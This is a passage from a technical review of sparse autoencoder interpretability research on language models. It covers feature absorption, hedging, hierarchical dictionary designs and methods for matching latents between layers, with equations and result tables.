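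In language models, the researchers counted a word as a case of absorption only if the probe classified it correctly while all the main latents for its letter were inactive, and a single other latent aligned with the probe dominated the effect on the answer. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases where the parent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed information. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

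Requiring that none of the main latents fire distinguishes absorption from ordinary splitting. In a layer-0 dictionary, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on tokens that start with an uppercase L. Together they cover the letter, but anyone who looked only at the lowercase latent would mistake the split for a large gap in coverage.

*A Geometric View* disputes that the absorbing latents are children. It identified 7,067 of them across 31 dictionaries, and none fired mostly on tokens where its letter's main latent also fired. That alone is weak evidence, since a latent that takes tokens away from its parent overlaps with it less. The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens these latents fire on do not start with the letter. In a dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and a latent for the letter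 sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. The "st" latent also fires on "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. Other absorbing latents respond to a word together with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor".

So absorption can occur between two concepts that overlap without forming a strict hierarchy, if the saving on shared tokens outweighs the error that the added direction causes elsewhere. Finding that one latent absorbs cases from another is therefore a reason to look for a parent-child relationship, but not proof of one.

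In TopK dictionaries, a parent that does not fire with its child often still has a positive score, but other latents score higher. The paper examined tokens where a child fired without its parent and measured the parent's score before the TopK step, which discards all but the highest scores. With 20 active latents, the parent's score was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. Scores from before the TopK step could therefore reveal some parents that the final activations miss. Raising L0 slightly would not make many of these parents fire, because even in dictionaries with 80 or more active latents, the parent's median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900.

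### The same hierarchy at different L0

If absorption comes from pressure to use few latents, relaxing that pressure should restore the parent. *A Geometric View* tested this in TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. A letter's parents are the latents that best match its probe, and a child is any other latent for which at least half of the tokens belong to that letter.

| | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
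|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a parent fires when a child fires | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens where only a child fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Letters for which the main parent fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Precision of the main parent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

A coverage threshold of 0.9 would reject the typical pair at an L0 of 40 and accept it at an L0 of 160. The language model is the same in both cases, so the change is not evidence of how the model organizes letters.

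The last column shows that higher coverage is an improvement only if the parent's precision holds up. At an L0 of 640, coverage is nearly perfect, but the main parent of one letter fires on most tokens of about nine letters, making it another latent that covers almost everything. Precision had already halved by an L0 of 160.

Comparing hierarchies from two dictionaries with different L0 will produce parents that seem to appear or vanish even if the underlying concepts are identical, so a claim that one latent is the parent of another should state the dictionary's L0. Width and design also matter. At an L0 of 40, a TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents had a coverage of 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the wider one. A ReLU dictionary of the larger width also reached only 0.65, even with an L0 of 187.

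Stronger sparsity can eventually remove the children instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare two ways to represent $k$ related children that are present at once. Each child consists of a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length $\alpha$. Using $k$ child latents costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity and leaves no error. Using a single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

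$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two children and approaches $\alpha^2$ for many. When only one child is present, no penalty is high enough to cause merging, so the formula does not predict that days of the week would merge into a weekday latent. Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for this merging, which nearly reverses the term's original meaning. In their usage the parent takes over from its children, while in the first-letter experiment a specific latent takes over from the parent.

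### Hedging

A narrow dictionary has no room for the children that would absorb a parent latent's cases, but a latent there may blend the general concept with its most common special cases. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show this with an SAE that has a single latent and data with two perpendicular features. The parent feature is present in 25% of inputs, and the child feature in a fifth of those. The latent learned a mix of the two, with the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength.

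The reconstruction term is responsible. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the components of the latent's direction along the parent and the child. With the best activation for each input, the squared error is smallest when the direction captures as much of the data as possible, that is, when

$$0.20\,u_1^2 + 0.05\,(u_1+u_2)^2$$

is as large as it can be for a direction of length one. The first term comes from inputs with the parent alone, and the second from inputs with both. The maximum is at $u_2 \approx 0.24\,u_1$, in line with the experiment. The pure parent direction leaves an average error of 0.050, and the blend reduces it to 0.038. Being slightly wrong about every input is cheaper than being right about most and missing the child completely.

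More sparsity pressure does not help in this case because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding the child to the latent does not make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

Absorption, which gets worse in wider dictionaries, leaves the parent's decoder direction intact but adds gaps to its firing. Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and distorts both the encoder and the decoder. For example, a weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents may cover every day but still lean toward whichever day was most common in the training text. This would raise its cosine with that day's latent in a wider dictionary for a reason unrelated to meaning.

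To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and continued training. They trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had included a component for a concept missing from the dictionary, that component should shrink once a new latent represents the concept. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what would be expected for random directions. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but remained above zero at 65,536.

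This procedure also suggests a parent for each new latent. In one case, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that introduces several kinds of link. This is a plausible parent, and the method found it without counting how often the two latents fire together. However, the method requires retraining the dictionary, and concepts that are merely correlated would produce the same result.

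### Building levels into the dictionary

Some designs try to create parents during training instead of searching for them afterward. A Matryoshka SAE divides its list of latents into nested prefixes and adds up a reconstruction error for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity terms}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. If a general latent in the first prefix didn't fire on "short" because a specific latent later in the list covered it, the first prefix would reconstruct that word poorly. This discourages absorption. But each early prefix acts as a narrow dictionary, which causes hedging.

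Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two problems by giving each prefix its own weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix almost cancelled both effects. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, they set each prefix's weight to a fixed fraction of the next larger prefix's weight. With a fraction of about 0.75, the dictionaries did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on several measures. They doubt that any single set of weights can suit every latent.

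A Matryoshka SAE favors general latents early in the list but does not record which later latents belong to them. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues does. It arranges latents in two or four levels and assigns each one either a parent in an earlier level or no parent. A child's activation is set to zero unless its parent fires:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

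During training, latents that have stopped firing can move to parents that account for more of the remaining error. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

This loss is meant to ensure that the reconstruction condition holds. When a perpendicular parent and child together perfectly reconstruct a child concept of length one, an ordinary loss is zero however the reconstruction is split between them, even if the parent is unrelated to the concept. The extra term is the error that remains when only the parent is used. This error is $1-S_p^2$, where $S_p$ is the parent's cosine with the concept, so it is largest when the parent is unrelated. It would be lowest if the parent represented the child's concept outright, which Cao and colleagues accept as a possible outcome. A parent with many children would presumably represent a mixture of their concepts,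 which again resembles hedging.

The test used Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small at L0 values from 32 to 80. It sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and checked whether the parent and child directions were both among the five best matches to the child's probe. A substantially larger share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka, ordinary TopK or matching-pursuit dictionaries. (A matching-pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over.) Within a Tree SAE, the assigned children passed slightly more often than children found by coverage. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to divide up their parent's cases.

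Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding absorption, and they reconstructed activations better. Their advantage in parent–child pairs is partly built in, since the loss rewards what the test measures. Coverage isn't evidence here, because the activation rule guarantees it for every assigned pair. Some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition, and the rigid structure leaves more latents that never fire.

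### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Coverage and the reconstruction condition each apply to one pair of latents at a time. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements that a whole hierarchy should satisfy and give a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent has a recognizable meaning | Similarity among the images that activate it |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
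| Siblings belong together | Similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Coverage |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of joint firings in which it is |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings with at least one child active |
| Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

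The first measure also underlies the second. For a latent $f$, it is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the latent:

$$s(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,\text{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $e_i$ is a vector that summarizes the image. Pictures of roosters resemble each other more than pictures of birds do, so a higher value should mean a more specific latent. On the human-made categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the child was more specific by this measure in 94% of links.

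The researchers trained six kinds of SAE on encodings from three image-capable models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. Each dictionary had about 6,144 latents and an L0 of 64. One kind was an ordinary TopK SAE, and two were Matryoshka designs. The first Matryoshka design nests dictionary widths, as described above, while the second nests sparsity levels, so it must reconstruct an image from its 64 most active latents, from its 128 most active, and so on up to all of them. A fourth design penalizes separate groups of latents to different degrees, and a fifth uses matching pursuit. The last, a hierarchical SAE, has 361 top-level latents with 16 children each. At most 32 top-level latents can fire on an image, each with one of its children.

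Only the hierarchical SAE comes with a finished graph. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents when coverage, weighted by the child's activation, reached 0.9. They also removed any latent whose children made up more than 5% of the dictionary, which excludes latents that would count as parents of almost everything. The table shows the graphs for CLIP, except for matching pursuit, which produced none. The average number of parents is calculated from their counts of links and latents.

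| Design | Latents in the graph | Average parents per child | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Nested widths | 1,012 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 2.1 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the ordinary TopK dictionary, children usually had more specific meanings than their parents, and siblings had similar meanings. But parents rarely fired together with any of their children, and the strengths of parent and child were poorly matched. The separate-groups design was no better overall. Nesting widths reduced absorption but gave mostly abstract latents, with no clear difference in specificity between parents and children.

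Nesting sparsity gave the best combination of consistent joint firing and depth, and only its graph had many latents beyond two levels. Some of the consistency in joint firing may come from redundancy. The average Jaccard similarity between siblings was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for TopK, and about 1,700 latents had a closest sibling that scored above 0.5. Below the second level, children were hardly more specific than their parents.

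In the hierarchical SAE, parents were typically more specific than their children, even though the design guaranteed orderly joint firing. The child was more specific in close to 0% of links, compared with the 50% expected if specificity were random. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most activated one child had nothing obvious in common. The specificity measure does not distinguish abstract latents from incoherent ones, since both respond to dissimilar images. The result therefore means that most children had not learned a clear concept, rather than that they had learned broader ones. These dictionaries were trained on images, and the design may do better on text.

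All the designs showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but grows weaker as the child grows stronger. In each design, the parent's and child's strengths were negatively correlated in many families. Coverage cannot detect this because it depends only on whether the parent is above zero. Unequal strengths are not always a fault, though. An egg latent may reasonably fire more strongly than its parent, a chicken latent, if the picture clearly shows an egg but not the animal that laid it.

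The researchers used coverage to draw the links, so the high coverage in these graphs is not a finding. When they instead used masked cosine similarity, which compares two latents' activations only where the child fires, coverage fell and the strengths of parent and child agreed less well. The ranking of the designs stayed much the same. For matching pursuit, this alternative did produce a graph, but its average coverage was 0.12, and the child was the more specific latent in only 3% of links.

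### Why a child may need several parents

In the four CLIP graphs that Grandien and colleagues built from coverage, children had more than one parent on average. A composition such as "blue square" needs two parents by definition. Other cases depend on how the model represents its input. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and in one CLIP dictionary a latent for "pool" has both swimming pools and billiards below it. A billiards latent could equally belong under a latent for indoor games.

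*A Geometric View* found that in Gemma 2 2B, the latent that best covers a letter usually responds to that letter anywhere near the start of a token. Tokens that start with "tw" can therefore fall under the latents for both T and W. The latent for the first letter covered 96% of two-letter prefixes, and the latent for the second letter covered 44%. Assigning each concept to the smallest latent that covered it put "tw" under W, although a person would put it under T.

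Word meanings followed human categories no better. Lists of words such as weekdays and months often had their own latents, but in 60% of cases these did not lie within the latent for the broader group, such as time, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same groups. A missing link between a weekday latent and a time latent is therefore common and does not show that either was matched incorrectly.

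Grandien and colleagues therefore define a hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph. Links run from parent to child, a child may have several parents, and no chain of links leads back to its starting point. They also drop a direct link when a longer path already implies it. For example, if a bird latent links to a chicken latent, which links to a rooster latent, the graph has no direct link from bird to rooster. A tree allows only one parent per child. In a Tree SAE, the "tw" latent would have to go under either T or W, and this choice would affect when it fires, because a child can fire only when its parent does.

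## Matching latents between layers

Two dictionaries from the same site describe the same activations, so any difference between them comes from training. At different layers the activations also differ, because the layers in between change them. A match between layers can mean that the model carried a direction forward unchanged, or that it now represents the same content along a new direction. Comparing decoder directions finds only the first kind of match, and finding the second requires evidence about when latents fire.

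### What changes from one layer to the next

Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. If layer 5 adds a direction with strength 3 and no later layer changes it, the direction still has strength 3 at layer 9, and a dictionary trained there may well learn it again. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's additions relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays small until the last few layers. In a model like this, directions should be easiest to match between layers in the second half, excluding those last few.

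A direction of constant strength has less influence in later layers because the residual stream grows in length and each sublayer reads a rescaled copy of it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites measurements by Heimersheim and Turner in which this length grows exponentially with depth. Once the length has doubled, the direction has about half the influence. The rescaling step also has learned weights. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that in 16 pretrained models these weights grow and rotate from layer to layer, so two layers may also read the same direction differently.

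In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested how far directions carry over between layers. They trained a single SAE on the activations of every layer, so that each latent had the same direction throughout the model. On a given token, latents were often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on afterward. Latents spanned more layers in larger models, where neighboring layers have more similar activations. The design may exaggerate how often latents are limited to one layer, because only 32 could fire at each layer and a direction could be present but excluded by stronger ones.

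In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model. Each latent had one activation per token but a separate decoder direction at every layer, so its direction could vary between layers. Most latents' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent remained strong.

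MLPs seem to cause part of this drift. A second crosscoder covered the residual stream just before an MLP and that MLP's output. Latents present in both had only weakly correlated directions in the two places, which suggests that the MLP passed on the same content along a different direction. The MLP also computed new latents from old ones, and the new latents can be more general than their inputs. For example, one new latent fires on words that indicate uniqueness, and its strongest inputs are latents that each fire on one such word, like "special" or "exceptional", in particular contexts.

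### SAE Match

SAE Match, the method that Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, works from the weights alone. It assumes that two layers have largely the same latents in a different order, and looks for the reordering, or permutation, that best lines them up. If $w_i^A$ and $w_j^B$ are the decoder vectors of latents at layers $A$ and $B$, it chooses the permutation $\pi$ that gives

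$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\lVert w_i^A - w_{\pi(i)}^B \big\rVert^2$$

Expanding the square gives the two squared lengths minus twice the dot product. Every permutation uses each vector exactly once, so the lengths add up to the same total whatever the order, and only the dot products matter:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i^A \cdot w_{\pi(i)}^B$$

For directions of length one, this is one-to-one assignment by cosine similarity, which a linear assignment solver such as the Hungarian algorithm can handle. For two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, the solver needs a table of 268 million dot products. Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights and the offsets in the matching, but decoder vectors alone worked about as well. Encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

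What sets the method apart is a step called parameter folding, which moves each latent's JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$ into the weights:

$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\,d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Here $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector and $b_i$ its encoder offset. Folding divides the latent's activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies its decoder vector $d_i$ by $\theta_i$, so the reconstruction stays the same. The folded vector $\theta_i d_i$ is the smallest contribution the latent can make when it fires.

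Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the thresholds rise through the layers of Gemma 2 2B along with the length of the activations. Decoder directions all have length one, so they cannot reflect this growth. Folding restores it, so the method compares contributions at the scale of the model's activations.

The algebra suggests a slightly different reason why folding helps. With folded decoder vectors, the quantity to maximize is

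$$\sum_i \theta_i^A\,\theta_{\pi(i)}^B \cos\big(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\big)$$

Doubling every threshold at layer $B$ would double every permutation's total and leave the best permutation unchanged, so scaling all of a layer's thresholds equally has no effect on the decoder part of the match. Differences in threshold within a layer do affect it, because latents with high thresholds count for more and tend to be matched with each other. In the full method, folding also changes the balance between encoder and decoder. Higher thresholds shrink the encoder terms and enlarge the decoder terms, which are more reliable for matching.

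### Judging the matches by their labels

To test the matches, Balagansky and colleagues used one dictionary of 16,384 latents per layer, with labels that GPT-4o had written for Neuronpedia. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, compared the labels of matched latents and judged them the same, maybe the same, or different. In the examples in its instructions, "Words related to data labeling and classification" is the same as a label about identifiers in a structured format, maybe the same as one about scientific observation and measurement, and different from one on an unrelated topic. Each experiment covered 100 paths through 16 layers, or about 1,600 judgments.

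Folded matching got better judgments than unfolded matching. It also had a lower squared error on folded weights, but that is weaker evidence because folded matching minimizes that error. Pairs with a lower error were more likely to have similar labels, but the typical error varied between layers, so a cutoff chosen for one pair of layers would not suit another.

Almost no pairs counted as "same" in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The researchers' main explanation is uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, and choosing dictionaries with more similar values made the matched latents better at reconstructing the next layer. Uneven sparsity can hardly be the whole explanation, since L0 is steady at 68 to 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, before the number begins to rise. Poor labels may also contribute. Matched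 latents in the early layers fired together to some extent, which suggests that some matches were real but the labels did not show it. Early latents may respond to several unrelated things, and a short label would then capture only one of them.

Another test used the matches to skip a layer. The researchers encoded the activations at layer $t$, reordered the latents to match layer $t+1$, and decoded them with the dictionary of layer $t+1$. From layer 10 on, replacing the real activations with the result did little damage to the model's predictions. A simpler substitute, which needs no matching, is to encode and decode layer $t$ with its own dictionary and use the output as the activations of layer $t+1$. This did clearly better than the matched version in the early layers and about equally well in later ones. Success at skipping a layer may therefore show mainly that neighboring layers are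 similar.

These results describe only labels from 2024 and dictionaries with uneven L0, so they don't give a general rate at which Gemma's latents persist.

### Composing permutations

A permutation from layer 10 to layer 11 and another from layer 11 to layer 12 together give one from layer 10 to layer 12:

$$P^{(A\to C)} \approx P^{(B\to C)}\,P^{(A\to B)}$$

Composing permutations between neighboring layers saves computation, because a model with 26 layers has 325 pairs of layers but only 25 neighboring pairs. Balagansky and colleagues compared composed permutations with direct ones, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. Labels of directly matched latents grew less alike as the layers got farther apart, but remained noticeably similar for about five layers. Composed permutations did reasonably well over short distances, especially late in the model, but did worse than direct ones over longer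 distances.

A permutation gives every latent a partner, even one with no counterpart. If a latent in layer 12 disappears at layer 13, the permutation pairs it with some leftover latent, and the match to layer 14 then starts from that leftover latent. A direct comparison of layers 12 and 15 doesn't depend on what happened at layer 13. Like any one-to-one assignment, a permutation also misses splits and merges, as the researchers acknowledge.

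### Semantic optimal transport

Semantic optimal transport, which Cao, Do and Thai (2026) proposed in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, ignores decoder directions. It describes a latent by the contexts in which it fires. For each latent, the method finds the 500 tokens with the strongest activations and gives each a weight in proportion to its activation:

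$$w_{i,t} = \frac{f_i(t)}{\sum_s f_i(s)}$$

The weights add up to 1. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same number doesn't change the weights, so growth in activations between layers needs no correction.

The next step puts the contexts of both latents in the same space. If the latents come from layers 5 and 11, for example, the method looks up the model's layer-11 activations on the tokens for both latents. Each latent is then a weighted cloud of points in this shared reference space.

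The Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, if each point is a pile of sand and effort is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. With $z_p$ for the position of token $p$ in the reference space, the distance is

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\,\lVert z_p - z_q \rVert$$

where $\gamma_{pq}$ is the amount moved from point $p$ of latent $i$ to point $q$ of latent $j$. The amounts leaving each point must add up to its weight $w_{i,p}$, and the amounts arriving must add up to $w_{j,q}$. The two latents need not fire on any of the same tokens, as long as they fire on tokens with similar activations.

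An invented example on a line shows why comparing whole clouds might work better than comparing averages. Latent A has half its weight at 0 and half at 10, latent B has half at 1 and half at 11, and latent C has all its weight at 5. Turning A into B means moving all the weight by 1, so the distance between them is 1. The distance from A to C is 5, because all the weight has to move by 5. But A and C have the same average position, so comparing averages would give a distance of 0 between them and match A with C instead of B.

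Computing this transport distance for every pair would take too long, so the method computes it only for the 25 candidates with the closest averages. It then selects the candidate with the smallest transport distance as the match. The method therefore misses a good match if its average is not among the 25 closest. Several latents may have the same match.

The researchers also prove that if sampling error changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$. A match whose true gap is larger than $2\epsilon$ will therefore stay the same when the text changes. Matches with a small gap should carry a warning that they may change.

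### A comparison on GPT-2 and Gemma

Cao, Do and Thai compared their method with two measures based on decoder vectors: cosine similarity, and the distance between vectors scaled as in SAE Match. For 100 latents in each setting, the language model gpt-oss-120b wrote a caption for each latent in a pair from its activating tokens, then judged from the captions whether the two were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged similar, averaged over five rounds of judging. The chained versions match latents one layer at a time.

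| Model and layers | Semantic optimal transport | Cosine | Scaled distance | Cosine, chained | Scaled distance, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
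| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Between neighboring layers of GPT-2, cosine similarity matches latents almost as well as optimal transport and uses a fraction of the compute. All methods do much worse when the layers are farther apart. In Gemma, optimal transport performs much better than the other methods at every distance.

Much of the contrast between the models may arise because the GPT-2 dictionaries were trained on the residual stream and the Gemma ones on MLP outputs. An MLP output is only what one layer's MLP adds to the residual stream, so directions in layer 12's output aren't carried over into layer 13's, and the two MLPs could represent the same subject along unrelated directions. The Gemma results show that decoder directions are a poor guide for matching latents between MLP outputs, but they don't establish whether the same is true of Gemma's residual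 stream, which Balagansky and colleagues studied.

Chaining lowers the share of similar pairs most in GPT-2. From layer 5 to layer 11, the share falls from 20.0% with direct comparison to 7.8% with chaining for cosine similarity, and from 22.2% to 6.8% for scaled distance. Compounding errors would explain the size of the drop. If each of the six steps succeeded 66.2% of the time, independently of the others, only 8.4% of chains would be correct. The same calculation for the 13 steps between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma predicts almost no correct chains, yet the judge still rated 9.4% of the cosine chains as similar. Some of those are probably coincidences, and perhaps many of the 10.0% found by direct comparison are too.

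The scaled-distance columns are only a partial test of SAE Match, because the researchers looked for each latent's nearest neighbor instead of the best permutation. Growth between layers can change which decoder vector is nearest, but it cannot affect the best permutation of those vectors.

The scoring also favors optimal transport, because the captions come from activating tokens and only optimal transport uses those tokens to choose the match. In a second test, which did not rely on captions, the researchers replaced the latents of one dictionary with their matches from the other and measured how well the language model still predicted text. Despite the large difference in captions, the losses in the neighboring Gemma layers were almost equal, at 2.74784 for optimal transport and 2.74774 for cosine similarity.

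Human judges also gave some support to matching by optimal transport. Cao, Do and Thai took latents that respond to single-digit addition from one Gemma layer and plotted each latent's activations on a grid of all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. A latent for "the first number is 5" appears as one bright row. Ten volunteers, who did not know which method had produced each match, preferred the matches from optimal transport. This result shows that optimal transport can tell closely related latents apart within a layer, but not that it can do so between layers.

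The transport step may matter less than the shared space. Replacing each cloud with its weighted average lowered the share of similar pairs only from 68.2% to 66.4% between GPT-2's neighboring layers and from 58.6% to 55.2% between Gemma's. Between Gemma layers 12 and 25, the share rose from 33.6% to 39.6%, but a separate run of the full method on those layers gave 37.6%, so differences of a few points mean little. The method also needs few contexts. With 16 tokens per latent instead of 500, the score between Gemma layers 12 and 13 was 61.0%, and even the single strongest token gave 37.6%, well above cosine similarity. Averaging a latent's strongest contexts at a common layer could therefore provide most of the benefit without the transport calculation.

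### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. In the basic version, every layer contributes to a single list of latent activations, and each layer has its own decoder:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Latent 500 is then the same latent at every layer by construction, whatever happens to its direction. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and charges each latent for the length of its direction at every layer:

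$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert$$

A latent can save on the penalty by shrinking its direction at layers where it contributes little.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of crosscoders with a hypothetical model in which two features persist for several layers and combine into a third. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, most of them duplicates, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, also presents crosscoders as a way to remove duplicates before tracing a model's computations.

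A latent in a basic crosscoder can read from layers later than some of those it reconstructs, although the model does not compute earlier layers from later ones. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists public crosscoders of this kind for every Gemma 3 model. Each covers only the four spaced-out layers that also have the widest choice of SAEs, so they cannot show what happens between adjacent layers.

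Training a crosscoder on 18 layers takes as much computation as training 18 separate SAEs that each have as many latents as the whole crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder had a much lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* that a crosscoder mixes its layers, which makes it hard to adjust a latent at only one layer. Their alternative chooses one layer for each token and sends that layer's activations through a shared SAE. This SAE is much smaller than a crosscoder, but it requires each latent to keep the same direction at every layer, and the drift in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder makes it doubtful that latents do so.

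A more serious problem is that a crosscoder latent may not span layers in the way its weights suggest. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) examined this in *fmxcoders*, using crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. They set the activations of one layer to zero, measured the average relative change $S_i^\ell$ in each latent's activation, and computed

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

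A latent that depends on a single layer scores 1, and one that depends equally on all eight scores 8. The average was about 2 on Pythia 410M. The same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder directions gave more than 7. A typical latent therefore has decoder directions of similar length at all eight layers, but whether it fires depends mostly on one or two layers.

A crosscoder latent's decoder direction at layer 9 does not establish that the latent's content from layer 5 is still present there. The direction could instead reflect something else at layer 9 that tends to occur when the latent fires at layer 5. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct layer 9 from its latents, so decoding correlated content can reduce its reconstruction error whether or not the meaning is the same.

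Demou and colleagues also found that standard crosscoders reconstructed activations worse than single-layer SAEs, with a squared error of 3.29 against 1.58 on Gemma 2 2B. This need not contradict the earlier result, which held the total number of latents fixed. Eight SAEs as wide as the crosscoder would have eight times as many latents in total.

The remedy builds each latent's weights at different layers from shared components. It also hides layers at random during training, with a probability of 5%, so that a latent relying on one layer is often wrong. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the average score on Pythia 410M, but sharing components alone did not raise it. On Gemma 2 2B, the error fell to 2.07, still above that of the single-layer SAEs, and the number of latents that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept rose from 405 to 3,319. These results come from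 single training runs on eight layers, and the best settings seemed to vary between models.

Even a good crosscoder learns its own latents rather than matching existing ones. These latents need their own labels, and matching them between two crosscoders of different widths is the same problem as matching latents between two SAEs.

### Training neighboring dictionaries to correspond

A compromise is to keep one dictionary per layer but train neighboring ones to fit together, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does. The latents at one layer predict the next layer's activations, and the next layer's encoder turns that prediction into latents. The loss compares these predicted latents with the ones that actually fire there. Training starts at the output and works backward, so the target dictionary is finished first. The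 method takes about 1.5 times as long as training ordinary SAEs.

To measure correspondence, they multiply each latent's decoder direction by the encoder vectors of the next layer:

$$M_{ji} = e_j^{(\ell+1)} \cdot d_i^{(\ell)}$$

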